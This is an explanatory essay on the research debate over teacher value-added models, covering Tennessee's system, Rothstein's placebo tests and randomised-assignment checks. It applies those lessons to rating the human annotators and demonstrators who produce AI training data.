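# What the Teacher Value-Added Debate Teaches About Rating AI Annotators and Demonstrators by Outcomes

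## What a value-added score is, and how annotators and demonstrators are rated

A value-added model estimates a teacher's effect on students' test scores after adjusting for the students' earlier scores and other traits. Tennessee began using one in the early 1990s, and most other US states later added some measure of student growth to their teacher evaluations. Economists and statisticians have argued ever since about whether value-added scores measure the teacher or the students the teacher was assigned.

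Developers of AI systems similarly need to know which of their paid annotators and demonstrators do better work. Annotators label, rank or grade items used to train or test a system. Demonstrators perform a task, such as steering a robot arm or writing a model answer, so that a system can learn to imitate it. One way to judge these people is by the results of their work instead of by watching how they do it. This produces an outcome-based rating, of which a teacher's value-added score is a heavily studied example.

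### From raw scores to gains

Average test scores reflect both what a school or teacher did and what students already knew when they arrived. *How do you know if an elementary school is helping students learn?* (Barnum, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of students at P.S. 307, an elementary school in Brooklyn, were proficient on the 2025 state exams, less than half the city average. That figure alone doesn't show how much the school helped them learn. *The Measure of Education* (Baker and Xu, 1995), a review for Tennessee's state comptroller, lists family income, parents' education and innate ability as common influences on scores, none of which a teacher controls.

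William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee, started looking for a way around this in the early 1980s. He decided to score teachers on how much their students improved, whatever level the students started from. From trials in three Tennessee school districts, he concluded that teachers differed measurably, that their estimated effects tended to stay consistent from year to year, and that students' gains were unrelated to their achievement when they entered the class.

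Few people noticed Sanders's method at first. Kupermintz recounts that a coalition of small rural districts then sued the state over unequal school funding, and that the legislature, under pressure from business, attached strict accountability to the reform that followed. Sanders spent about four months of 1990 at the state capitol promoting his system. When it looked as if legislators might adopt it, he told Education Week (2000), "I was like the dog that chased the car." The legislature wrote his method into the Education Improvement Act of 1992.

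Students sat standardised tests in five subjects each spring, and Sanders's centre linked each student's results across years, which it managed for about 90 percent of records. The state then reported each school's gain, averaged over three years, as a percentage of the gain in a national sample. Schools that reached 100 percent in every subject and met their other goals, such as attendance, could share in bonus money. Districts that fell short risked being put on probation and, after two years of it, having their superintendent removed. Individual teachers' scores were due in 1995, and only the teacher, administrators and the school board would see them.

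Baker and Xu found the early numbers hard to make sense of. Some schools went from 200 percent of the national gain in one year to zero or below in the next. Tennessee's seventh-graders reached 331 percent of the national gain in social studies, but the national gain for that grade was only four points, compared with twelve for the grade above. Sanders replied that large swings were to be expected early on and would shrink.

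After 2009, the federal government began encouraging states to use student outcomes to evaluate teachers. Principals at the time rated nearly all teachers satisfactory, although research showed that teachers differed a good deal. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) describes two incentives. One was Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion grant competition whose scoring favoured states that used student outcomes in teacher evaluations. The other was a waiver from the No Child Left Behind Act, which required every student to be proficient by 2014. Education Week's *ESSA Loosens Reins on Teacher Evaluations, Qualifications* (2016) reports that the Education Department granted these waivers from 2011, partly on condition that states set up new evaluation systems. A 2010 Tennessee law made value added 35 percent of the annual evaluation for teachers in tested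 subjects, according to SCORE's *What Teachers Say About TVAAS* (2016).

The number of states requiring objective measures of student growth in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, according to the National Council on Teacher Quality's *State of the States 2019*. Not all of those measures were value-added models. *The Shrinking Use of Growth* (Croft, Guffy and Vitale, 2018) notes that many teachers work in grades or subjects with no state test, so "growth" also covered schoolwide averages and learning targets for a teacher's own class.

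Teachers and parents then objected, opponents sued in five states, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which dropped the federal requirement. Croft and colleagues counted 158 state bills on the subject over the next two and a half years. Of the 84 that dealt with the weight of growth in evaluations, 41 would have reduced that weight or allowed a reduction, and 20 would have removed growth. Education Week (2019) reported that the number of states requiring growth measures had fallen to 34 by 2019. NCTQ's *Teacher Evaluation* page lists 21 states that do not require them, which leaves 29. Gitomer and Marshall, in *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States*, hold that the research never justified the policy, while Wyckoff (2026), in *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, blames its failure on implementation rather than design.

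### The equation

Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, a review of the research, give the standard model. With school and classroom traits folded in among the student traits, it is

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is student $i$'s score this year and $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same student's score last year. The multiple $\beta_1$ is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so a student who was ten points above average last year will typically be six to eight points above it this year. $X_{it}$ holds the traits that school records contain, such as family poverty, home language and disability status, and $\beta_2$ adjusts for them. $\beta_0$ is a constant. $\theta_j$ is the effect of teacher $j$, which the model is meant to estimate. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error, which covers everything else, such as a bad night's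 sleep before the test, a lucky guess or a private tutor nobody recorded.

Last year's score is the most important control. It stands in for the student's whole history, including earlier teachers and home life, on the assumption that the score already reflects all of it. This is only roughly true. For instance, if parents respond to a weak teacher by helping more at home, their help is counted in $\theta_j$. Unlike most later researchers, Sanders left out student traits, arguing that his method already filtered out much of their influence.

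Suppose an analyst uses a whole district's data to predict each student's score as 18 plus 0.7 times last year's score, minus 2 if the student comes from a low-income family. Two teachers have four students each.

| Teacher | Last year | Low income | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | yes | 44 | 49 | +5 |
| A | 50 | yes | 51 | 52 | +1 |
| A | 50 | no | 53 | 57 | +4 |
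| A | 60 | no | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| B | 70 | no | 67 | 66 | −1 |
| B | 80 | no | 74 | 75 | +1 |
| B | 80 | no | 74 | 71 | −3 |
| B | 90 | no | 81 | 80 | −1 |

Teacher A's students scored an average of 3 points above their predicted scores this year, and Teacher B's scored an average of 1 point below theirs. These averages, +3 and −1, are the teachers' value-added scores. A's is higher even though A's class averaged 55 and B's averaged 73.

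Some models fix the multiple at 1, so they measure simple gains. With this method, the gap between the teachers would be 12 points instead of 4, because A's class gained 5 points and B's lost 7. Students who start very high tend to drift back toward the average, and a simple gain counts that drift against their teacher.

The order of the steps also matters. The example sets the adjustments first and then averages what is left over. Koedel and colleagues warn that this can over-correct, because if better teachers tend to work with richer students, the first step counts some of the teachers' effect as an effect of family income. Estimating everything at once can instead adjust too little.

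Four students are also very few. Analysts therefore commonly apply shrinkage, which pulls a noisy rating toward the group average in proportion to its imprecision:

$$\theta_j^{\text{shrunk}} = a_j\,\hat\theta_j + (1-a_j)\,\bar\theta, \qquad a_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda_j}$$

Here $\hat\theta_j$ is the raw estimate, $\bar\theta$ is the average teacher's value added, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of true teacher effects, and $\lambda_j$ is the error variance of this teacher's estimate. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, so $\sigma^2$ is 4, and luck moves a single student's score by a standard deviation of 4 points. Averaging over four students gives an error variance of 16/4 = 4. The weight is then 4/(4+4), or one half, and if the average teacher's value added is zero, Teacher A's +3 becomes +1.5. With 24 students, the same +3 would shrink only to about +2.6.

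That weight of one half is also the reliability of the rating, the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between teachers. Shrinkage gives an excellent teacher with a small class a score too close to the middle, and Koedel and colleagues cite two studies that found it did little to improve accuracy.

### How annotators and demonstrators get their ratings

Annotation managers mostly use simpler checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe expert review as the main method now in use. An expert checks a sample of the annotator's work, or the manager mixes in golden questions, which are items with known answers. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises making these questions indistinguishable from the rest and allows managers to rank annotators by the results. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts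 labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, the team mixed 100 texts with known answers into each round and discarded all the work of any annotator who scored below 70 percent.

These checks measure whether an annotator's answer matches a reference answer. If the expert who wrote the reference answer got an item wrong, an annotator who got it right loses a point. A match is also only indirect evidence of what the manager wants to know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes each annotator by a level of effort that the company never observes and has to estimate, like the teacher effect $\theta_j$.

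Agreement with peers needs no reference answer. Several people label the same item, and the outcome is whether an annotator's label matches the others'. This method fails where reasonable people differ. Much chatbot training relies on preference data, for which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues stress that such items usually have no true label. Annotators also rarely all see the same items, and *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to set a fair threshold for agreement.

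Liu and colleagues propose checking preference data for self-consistency by giving an annotator the same item twice, so that the outcome they are rated against is their own earlier answer. Someone who reads carefully should repeat their answers more often than someone flipping a coin. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and of little use. The check can also penalise annotators who improve, because their answers may change as they learn. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) lists learning through practice, along with tiredness and carelessness, among the reasons labels drift over time.

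The remaining option is to measure downstream performance, which is how well a model does after training on the data. This rating is the closest to value added because it is based on what a learner can do afterwards, while the others are based on the label itself. It is also the hardest to attribute to one person. Liu and colleagues call it an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort, since developers train on data from a mix of annotators and evaluate the model on dozens of metrics.

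There are fewer ways to rate demonstrators than annotators. Klie and colleagues observe that agreement between annotators usually does not apply to people who write text. Two good summaries of one article can have almost no sentences in common. Self-consistency has the same problem, since a good writer may write something different the second time. That leaves expert review and downstream performance. For someone steering a robot arm, downstream performance would be how often the trained robot succeeds.

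It is hard to tell how often teams use each method, because many do not report it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but papers still often left out how the team trained its annotators, how it settled disagreements and how closely the annotators agreed.

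### Classrooms, labelled items and pooled training

The school equation carries over quite well when someone scores labelled items one by one. The item takes the place of the student, and its difficulty takes the place of prior achievement. For example, two annotators might each check 100 posts for abuse. The first gets sarcastic posts and labels 70 correctly, while the second gets plain ones and labels 90 correctly. If annotators typically label 60 of the sarcastic posts and 95 of the plain ones correctly, the first annotator is 10 points above expectation and the second is 5 below. Raw accuracy ranks them in the wrong order, just as raw scores did with Teachers A and B.

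An annotation manager has some advantages over a school. Ten annotators can label the same post, whereas a student goes through fourth grade once, usually with one maths teacher. The manager can also assign items at random at almost no cost, without the complaints a school might get from parents. But the manager often has to estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of the people being rated, whereas a school can use a student's score from before the teacher arrived.

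When a developer instead combines everyone's data to train one model, the annotators are like teachers who share a single pupil, and there is no second class to compare. Suppose a model scores 60 on a benchmark before training on data from three annotators and 68 afterwards. Their contributions add up to 8 points, but they could be 8, 0 and 0, or 4, 4 and 0, or 10, 2 and −4. A longer benchmark would measure the total gain more precisely but wouldn't show how much each annotator contributed.

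A developer can address this by creating more students, either by training a separate model on each demonstrator's data or by retraining the pooled model with one person's data left out. Influence scores are another option, and they estimate the effect of leaving examples out without the retraining. Even then, the measured effect of one person's data depends on the other data used in training. If two careful annotators contributed similar data, removing either one's work changes the model little, so both look dispensable.

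### Sorting, chance, the choice of outcome and gaming

Four questions apply to teachers, annotators and demonstrators. The first is whether sorting, the non-random assignment of students or items, distorts the rating. Schools do not assign students to teachers at random, even within one building. The economist Jesse Rothstein illustrated this by testing for teachers' "effects" on students' scores from before the teachers had met them.

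In an early case in Tennessee, the state scored Scotts Hill School, which sits on a county line, separately for its students from Henderson County and Decatur County. The two results differed considerably, although the children shared the same classrooms. Sanders attributed the difference to the school pitching its teaching at lower achievers, more of whom came from Decatur. If he was right, the score still depended on which students the state counted. Similarly, a manager who sends the hardest items to the most trusted annotators will lower their accuracy. A rating method can also be right on average across many people and badly wrong about one of them.

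Chance affects scores even when assignment is random. If the *MultiProSE* score is the share of 100 known items labelled correctly, an annotator whose true accuracy is 75 percent will fall below the 70 percent cutoff about one time in ten and lose all their work.

A rating also depends on which outcome is measured. Scores on a spring test may not reflect what students retain years later, and a label that matches the expert's may not improve the model. Someone can therefore rank high on one measure and low on another even when neither contains any error.

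Finally, people change their behaviour in response to ratings. Baker and Xu worried in 1995 that Tennessee's teachers would drill test-taking skills, or that schools would move weak students into special education, where their scores would not count in classroom ratings. They also raised the possibility that students would fail on purpose to hurt a teacher they disliked. Similarly, an annotator who learns to recognise the golden questions can answer those carefully and rush the rest.

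## Placebo tests: effects that cannot be real

A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what students learned in fourth grade. If a value-added model shows fifth-grade teachers having such an effect, something other than their teaching is affecting the ratings. Economists call this check a placebo test, or falsification test. The best known is Rothstein's, which used North Carolina data and started a long argument about what an impossible effect proves.

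### How schools sort students

Schools have many reasons not to assign students to classes at random. *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* (Rothstein, 2009) describes the main ones. A principal may group students of similar ability so that one lesson suits the whole class, or may spread the strongest and weakest students evenly. A teacher known for teaching reading well may get the children who struggle with it. Principals split up students who cause trouble together. Some may reward teachers they like with easy students and try to drive out teachers they dislike by giving them difficult ones. Parents may press the school to give their child a particular teacher or to avoid one.

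Sorting is common. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) found that in more than 60 percent of New York City schools, classes in the same grade differed in their students' previous maths scores by more than chance would produce. In about a third of schools, the same teachers got similar students year after year. Hedvig Horvath had earlier found corresponding figures of about 60 percent and 40 percent in North Carolina.

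Sorting students doesn't bias a teacher's rating if the model adjusts for whatever the school sorted on. It can bias the rating when the school uses information beyond last year's score and the traits in its records. For example, a principal may know that a girl scored badly last spring because she had flu. Her score will probably rebound, and whichever teacher gets her will receive the credit.

Teachers know more about their students than the records show. *The Role of Teacher Private Information in Predicting Student Test Scores* (Aucejo, Gok Karci and Ugalde Araya, 2026) uses 762,108 yearly records of fourth and fifth graders in North Carolina from 2007 to 2011. On exam day, before anyone had seen the results, teachers judged each student's level on a scale of one to four. About 40 percent of the judgments differed from the level the student went on to score. Some of those differences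 must be teachers' mistakes, but of two students with the same score and background, the one whose teacher had expected more tended to do better the next year, usually under another teacher. In maths, the judgments explained more of the variation in later scores than gender, race, poverty, special education and English-learner status put together.

Aucejo and colleagues then added the judgments to a value-added model and found that, on average, the ratings changed little. Leaving the judgments out produced a forecast bias of 1.1 percent in maths and 3.1 percent in reading. Forecast bias is the share of a predicted difference between rated people that, on average, does not appear in later results, so a predicted gap of 10 points between two groups of teachers would be too large by about 0.1 points in maths and 0.3 in reading.

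Individual teachers' ratings could change much more. Some economists have proposed replacing the lowest-rated 5 percent of teachers. Of the teachers in that group under the old ratings, only 67.4 percent in maths and 63 percent in reading were still in it under the new ones. So a method can have little forecast bias and still have serious individual-level bias, which is the gap between a person's expected rating and their true effect.

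It is hard to tell how serious this is, because those percentages fit poorly with another result in the same study. About 90 percent of maths teachers and 86 percent of reading teachers stayed in the bottom tenth. Turnover in the bottom twentieth was roughly three times as high as in the bottom tenth, but it should be only slightly higher if ratings follow anything like a bell curve.

### Rothstein's test

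Rothstein (2008), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2010, tested three common value-added models. The data covered about 60,000 North Carolina students who were in fifth grade in 2001. Leaving out constants and school effects, the models are:

$$\text{Gains model:}\quad Y_{i5} - Y_{i4} = \theta_j + \varepsilon_{i5}$$

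$$\text{Prior-score model:}\quad Y_{i5} = \beta_1 Y_{i4} + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{i5}$$

$$\text{Fixed-effects model:}\quad Y_{ig} - Y_{i,g-1} = \mu_i + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here $Y_{ig}$ is student $i$'s score at the end of grade $g$, and $\theta_j$ is again the effect of teacher $j$.

The gains model works only if the classes would have gained equally under the same teacher. The prior-score model, which is the standard model without student traits, works if schools placed students with the same score last year into classes effectively at random. The fixed-effects model gives each student their own rate of progress, $\mu_i$, which the analyst estimates from several years of gains. It works even if schools sort students by that rate, but not if they react to how a student happened to do in a particular year.

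To test the gains model, Rothstein kept the fifth-grade teachers in the equation but replaced students' fifth-grade gains with their fourth-grade gains. If the classes were balanced, the teachers' "effects" should have vanished apart from noise. *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) reprints the results next to a replication that nearly matches them. After a correction for sampling noise, fifth-grade teachers' effects on fifth-grade gains had a standard deviation of 0.15 in maths and 0.11 in reading, where 1 is the standard deviation of students' scores. Their "effects" on fourth-grade gains, which cannot be real, had a standard deviation of 0.08 in both subjects, about half as large as the effects on fifth-grade gains in maths and three-quarters as large in reading.

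One innocent explanation would be that children who shared a fourth-grade teacher stay together in fifth grade, so the fourth-grade teacher's real effect is attributed to the fifth-grade teacher. To test this, Rothstein added the fourth-grade teachers to the model, using students who had stayed in the same school. The impossible effects did not shrink, and came to 0.09 in maths and about 0.1 in reading.

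To test the prior-score model, Rothstein compared students with the same fourth-grade score and checked whether their fifth-grade teacher predicted their third-grade score. It shouldn't have if schools had assigned these students to teachers effectively at random. Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the "Rothstein Test"*, report that these impossible effects had standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.15, although in some versions they were not statistically significant.

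The fixed-effects model needs a different check because it allows fifth-grade teachers to predict earlier gains, as they would if a school gave one teacher all the fast learners. But the model assumes that each student's own rate of progress is the same every year, so if a fifth-grade teacher's students gained a lot in fourth grade, they should also have gained a lot in third. Across teachers, the correlation between their students' third- and fourth-grade gains should be 1 once the analyst has removed the noise. In the reading scores that Rothstein analysed in 2009, it was −0.36.

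### How a lucky year becomes a bad rating

That negative correlation suggests that class lists depended on how students had done in particular years. This matters because unusual gains tend to reverse the next year. Rothstein found that students whose fourth-grade gains were one standard deviation above average typically had fifth-grade gains about 0.4 standard deviations below average.

Part of the reason is that the fourth-grade score is the end point of one gain and the starting point of the next, so good luck on that test raises the first gain and lowers the second. Suppose two fifth-grade classes both start with a real achievement level of 50, and both teachers raise it to 56. One class was lucky on the fourth-grade test and scored 54, while the other was unlucky and scored 46. If luck evens out on the fifth-grade test, both classes score 56. The first class then shows a gain of 2 points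 and the second a gain of 10, although their teachers taught equally well.

The prior-score model reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If it carries forward 0.7 of last year's score, it predicts that the lucky class will finish 5.6 points ahead. The classes finish with equal scores, so the gap between the teachers' ratings is 5.6 points instead of 8. Luck on the test doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Rothstein still found that high gains tended to precede low ones after he corrected for measurement error.

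He then estimated how much this sorting would bias reading ratings. He assumed that schools sorted students only on information in the records, including three earlier scores in each subject, family background, learning disabilities and hours of television. The true teacher effects had a standard deviation of 0.096. The last column of the table below is calculated from his other figures.

| What the model controls for | Standard deviation of bias | Bias variance as a share of true variance | Correlation of rating with true effect |
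|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the gain itself | 0.070 | 53% | 0.79 |
| Last year's reading score | 0.035 | 13% | 0.94 |
| Three earlier reading scores | 0.018 | 3% | 0.98 |

On this evidence, the gains model is poor and the prior-score model is fairly good. But these figures are optimistic, because principals and parents can act on information that isn't in any database. When Rothstein allowed for that, he concluded that even the best practical models might be substantially biased, depending on how much schools knew. The teacher judgments that Aucejo and colleagues studied are one example of such information.

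### Three objections

Goldhaber and Chaplin accept that Rothstein's test detects sorting, but argue that it is weak evidence of bias, because schools may be sorting on the same score that the model controls for. Suppose a principal assigns students to fifth-grade classes by fourth-grade score alone. The prior-score model adjusts for that score, so its estimates for the fifth-grade teachers should not be biased by the sorting.

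The model would still fail the test even though Rothstein also compared students with the same fourth-grade score, because his test assumes a straight-line relationship between third-grade and fourth-grade scores. The real relationship is curved, since fourth-grade teachers raise the scores of some groups of students and lower those of others. Class assignment isn't linear either, because it sorts students into separate groups. The error this leaves can therefore differ from one class to the next, and the test counts it as an effect of the fifth-grade teacher.

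Goldhaber and Chaplin showed this with simulated data in which they set each teacher's true effect. They created 200 schools, each with four teachers and 20 students per teacher. In one simulation, they assigned students using only last year's score and a random element. The ratings were unbiased, yet the model failed the test. The impossible effects had a standard deviation of 0.149, compared with 0.137 for the estimated effects on the current year. Both figures include sampling noise.

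Schools can also trigger a false alarm by using scores from two years back to assign students, perhaps because last spring's results arrive too late, or by keeping classmates together. Neither practice biases the ratings if earlier scores and teachers affect this year's results only through last year's score.

In *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, another version of the paper, Goldhaber and Chaplin add that the impossible effects can appear even when schools assign students to classrooms at random. In the 2012 simulations, this happened when schools kept old classmates together and assigned each group to a random teacher, but the model passed the test when schools assigned each student individually at random.

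The test can also miss real bias. For example, a principal might place children whose parents divorced over the summer with one especially patient teacher. The divorces would lower this year's scores but not earlier ones. When Goldhaber and Chaplin simulated a hidden factor like this, the model passed the test, but the correlation between ratings and true effects fell to 0.60 in one simulation and 0.47 in another. Rothstein has described his own test as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias.

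None of this shows that the gains model is unbiased. That model doesn't adjust for last year's score, so it can't correct for bias if schools sort students by that score. Nor does any of this show that the prior-score model is unbiased in North Carolina. Goldhaber and Chaplin agree that sorting probably causes some bias there, because a student's good and bad years tend to alternate, but they think the bias is small. In their simulation closest to Rothstein's data, the correlation between ratings and true effects was 0.99 after adjustment for noise. The dispute over the prior-score model is therefore mostly about the size of the bias. Economists later had a similar dispute over whether prior scores are a fair placebo in studies of teachers who change schools.

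Kinsler argues, on different grounds, that Rothstein's test of the fixed-effects model is unreliable when there are few students per teacher. He simulated 300 schools that sorted students only on their permanent ability, which the fixed-effects model allows. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a sound test should wrongly reject the model in 5 percent of simulations. Rothstein's test did so with 100 students per teacher, but it rejected the model in 11 percent of simulations with 50 students, 49 percent with 20, and 97 percent with 10. Rothstein's sample had about 11 students per teacher, so his test would almost certainly have rejected the model even if the model were correct.

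Kinsler built a replacement, which measures how much better a model fits the scores when it includes the students' future teachers. In simulations this gave about the right number of false alarms even with 10 students per teacher. On the North Carolina data, however, the fixed-effects model failed the new test as well. It passed only after Kinsler also dropped the assumption that a teacher's effect on scores lasts forever, which Rothstein's own results on fading effects contradict. If none of the effect carried over to the next year, the p-values were 0.99 in maths and 1.00 in reading. If 35 percent carried over each year, they were 0.87 and 0.99. (A p-value below 0.05 would have meant failure.)

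This pass looks unreliable. Kinsler's test assumes that the random part of a score varies equally for all students. The model failed again when he used tests that drop this assumption. He reasonably prefers his own test because the alternatives give too many false alarms in small samples. But p-values of 0.99 and 1.00 are odd. When all of a test's assumptions hold, a p-value above 0.99 is as rare as one below 0.01, so some assumption about the errors is probably wrong.

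His simulations are more useful for judging how much sorting harms the ratings. With 20 students per teacher, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.61 when schools sorted students on permanent ability alone. It fell only to 0.57 when schools also reacted to last year's luck. Most of the error in the ratings came from having so few students per teacher.

Cory Koedel and Julian Betts raised a third possibility in 2009, that sorting averages out over the years. A teacher who gets an unusually promising class one year may get an unpromising one the next. According to Goldhaber and Chaplin, Koedel and Betts found the same impossible effects as Rothstein when they rated teachers on a single year, but little sign of those effects when they used several classes.

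Averaging several years of data removes the bias from class assignments only if a teacher's luck with those assignments changes from year to year. Rothstein found that this assumption did not hold "even approximately" in North Carolina. A third of New York schools kept matching similar students to the same teachers, which also counts against it. If a principal always gives one teacher the struggling readers, ten years of data will have the same bias every year. Several years of data will still reduce the error that comes from chance.

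### Teachers who make children taller

As a placebo test, Bitler and colleagues fitted the usual value-added model to data on New York City fourth and fifth graders from 2007 to 2010, with height in place of test scores. The city's schools measure children's height each year as part of a fitness check. In fourth grade, a teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to students' height, or about two-thirds of an inch. The corresponding estimates for maths and English scores were 0.29 and 0.26 standard deviations.

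For sorting to explain this, schools would have to put fast-growing children in particular teachers' classes. The study found little sign of that. Only about a tenth of schools had classes that differed in students' previous height by more than chance would produce. A teacher's height effect in one year also barely predicted the next year's, with correlations between −0.17 and zero, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for maths. In most versions of the model, teachers who seemed to make children taller were no better or worse than others at raising scores. Bitler and colleagues can't rule out sorting on something nobody recorded, but they think chance is the better explanation.

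Chance here includes both which children land in which class and disturbances that hit a whole class for one year and then disappear. Randomly reshuffling students among teachers 499 times produced height effects with an average standard deviation of only about 0.05. Most of the 0.22 standard deviation in the actual data came from the one-year disturbances. For instance, if a gym teacher measures everyone in one class an inch too tall, the classroom teacher seems to have added an inch. Careless measurement probably isn't the full explanation, though, because similar effects appeared in a national survey in which trained assessors measured young children's heights.

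A teacher's result for a single year is roughly

$$u_j + v_{jt} + \bar{e}_{jt}$$

where $u_j$ is the teacher's lasting effect, $v_{jt}$ is the disturbance to that class in that year, and $\bar{e}_{jt}$ is the average of the individual students' luck. A bigger class makes $\bar{e}_{jt}$ smaller but does nothing to $v_{jt}$. To separate $u_j$ from $v_{jt}$, an analyst needs several classes per teacher. When Bitler and colleagues used models that make this separation, the height effects fell to zero, or in one model to about the level that reshuffling had produced. The effects on maths and English shrank but survived, at roughly 0.09 to 0.20. School systems rarely use such models, partly because they want to know how a teacher did this year.

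An impossible effect alone therefore doesn't prove sorting. Rothstein's result is harder to explain by a classroom disturbance, because his placebo outcome came from the year before the fifth-grade class existed. A disturbance in a fourth-grade class could affect his test only if children from that class moved into the same fifth-grade class. The effects also remained when he controlled for fourth-grade teachers.

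### A placebo test for annotators

An annotation project can copy Rothstein's test whenever more than one person labels each item. Suppose ordinary annotators label everything first, and a manager then sends each item to a second annotator, who may change the label. The second annotator can't have affected the first label. The project then tests whether the second annotator's identity helps predict how often the first labels are wrong.

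No one appears to have published such a test for annotators, so the following example uses invented numbers. The manager has one specialist, who gets the difficult items, and one generalist, who gets the rest.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the second annotator | 60% | 90% |
| Correct afterwards | 75% | 92% |
| Gain | +15 | +2 |
| What anyone relabelling the items would have reached | 68% | 91% |
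| Annotator's own contribution | +7 | +1 |

The 30-point gap in the first row is the impossible effect. With a few hundred items each, it is far too large to be luck, so the manager clearly gave the generalist easier items. Whether this distorts the rating depends on how the manager calculates it. Final accuracy puts the generalist 17 points ahead, mostly because of the easier items. The gain in accuracy puts the specialist 13 points ahead, but this overstates the specialist's contribution because some of the first labels were careless slips that any second look would have caught, much as a student's unlucky test score recovers the following year. Anyone relabelling the specialist's items would have brought them to 68 percent accuracy, so the specialist deserves credit for only 7 of the 15 points gained.

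A rating that subtracts the score anyone would have reached on the same items is fair to both, and puts the specialist 6 points ahead. The project would still fail the placebo test, because the items were just as unequal when they arrived. Goldhaber and Chaplin raised the same objection to the test for teacher value-added. Failing the test shows that the manager sorted the items, but a good rating may already adjust for that sorting.

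A stricter version of the test compares only items that match on everything the rating adjusts for. Suppose two ordinary annotators label each item before the manager assigns it to a later annotator, and the rating adjusts for the item's topic and whether the second label was correct. Among items that match on both, which later annotator gets an item shouldn't predict whether the first label was correct. If it does, the manager is assigning items using information that the rating leaves out.

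Failing a placebo test would be more worrying in annotation than in a school. An older test score may affect this year's result only through last year's score. But an item's difficulty persists, and each label is a separate, noisy sign of it, so whatever predicts errors in the first label will probably predict errors in the later annotator's labels too.

Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it. If the manager gave one annotator all the rush jobs, for example, the deadlines would lower that annotator's rating. The project would still pass, because the items would be no harder than anyone else's and the first labels no worse.

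False alarms like Kinsler's could also occur in projects where each annotator sees only a few items. A manager can check for them by shuffling the annotators' names among the items many times, as Bitler and colleagues did with students, and seeing how large the impossible effects get by chance. Post length could serve as the placebo outcome, as height did in the school research, since no annotator can change how many words a post contains. If annotators appear to affect length, the manager should look at how items reach them and whether they arrive in unusual batches.

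The answers used to judge the first labels must also come from someone other than the specialist being tested. Otherwise, each correct label that the specialist wrongly overrules counts as an error, and the specialist appears to have received worse items than they did.

Placebo tests cannot reveal the 68 percent, the most important number in the illustration. A manager can measure it directly by also sending a random share of the specialist's items to other annotators.

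## Randomised assignment and staff changes as tests of bias

A placebo test can show that schools sorted students, but it provides little evidence of how much the sorting distorted teachers' ratings. Random assignment measures the distortion more directly. An analyst first rates teachers in ordinary years, when principals decide who gets which class. A lottery then gives each teacher a new class. Because the lottery doesn't depend on anything about the students, including traits that no database records, any difference in the classes' results comes from the teachers or from chance. If the old ratings predict those differences correctly, sorting did not distort the ratings, at least on average.

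### Three experiments

Kane and Staiger (2008, *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*) ran this test in Los Angeles with pairs of teachers whom the district had recruited for a study of a national teaching certificate. Both teachers in a pair taught the same grade at the same school. Their principal drew up two class lists and had to be equally happy with either teacher taking either class. The district's central office then decided at random whether to swap the teachers. The analysis covered 78 pairs (156 classrooms) and 3,194 students in grades two to five. Kane and Staiger rated the teachers on four earlier years of scores, excluding those of any student who later took part in the experiment.

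For each pair, they compared the gap in ratings with the gap in results:

$$Y_2 - Y_1 = \lambda\,(R_2 - R_1) + \text{error}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two teachers' earlier ratings, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the average scores of the classes they got by lottery. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the share of a predicted gap that appears, on average, in the results. If the ratings put one teacher 0.2 standard deviations ahead of another, the gap between their classes will average 0.2 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the ratings understated the real differences. Forecast bias is $1-\lambda$. The analyst has to shrink the ratings before running this test, because noisy ratings exaggerate the gaps between teachers and would push $\lambda$ below 1 even without sorting.

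Ratings based on students' raw average scores had coefficients of 0.51 in maths and 0.42 in English, so about half of the apparent difference between teachers wasn't due to the teachers. Ratings that adjusted for the previous year's scores had coefficients close to 1. Ratings from the fixed-effects model, which gives each student a separate baseline, had coefficients near 2, so the model made teachers look much more alike than they were.

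The simple gains model also came close to 1, although it had done badly in Rothstein's placebo tests. Sorting may have been milder in Los Angeles than in North Carolina, or 78 pairs may have been too few to reveal the bias.

Ratings can be imprecise even when the coefficient is near 1. Kane and Staiger estimated that their best ratings captured just over half of the variation in teachers' true effects. The predictions were right on average, but results for individual pairs were often well above or below them.

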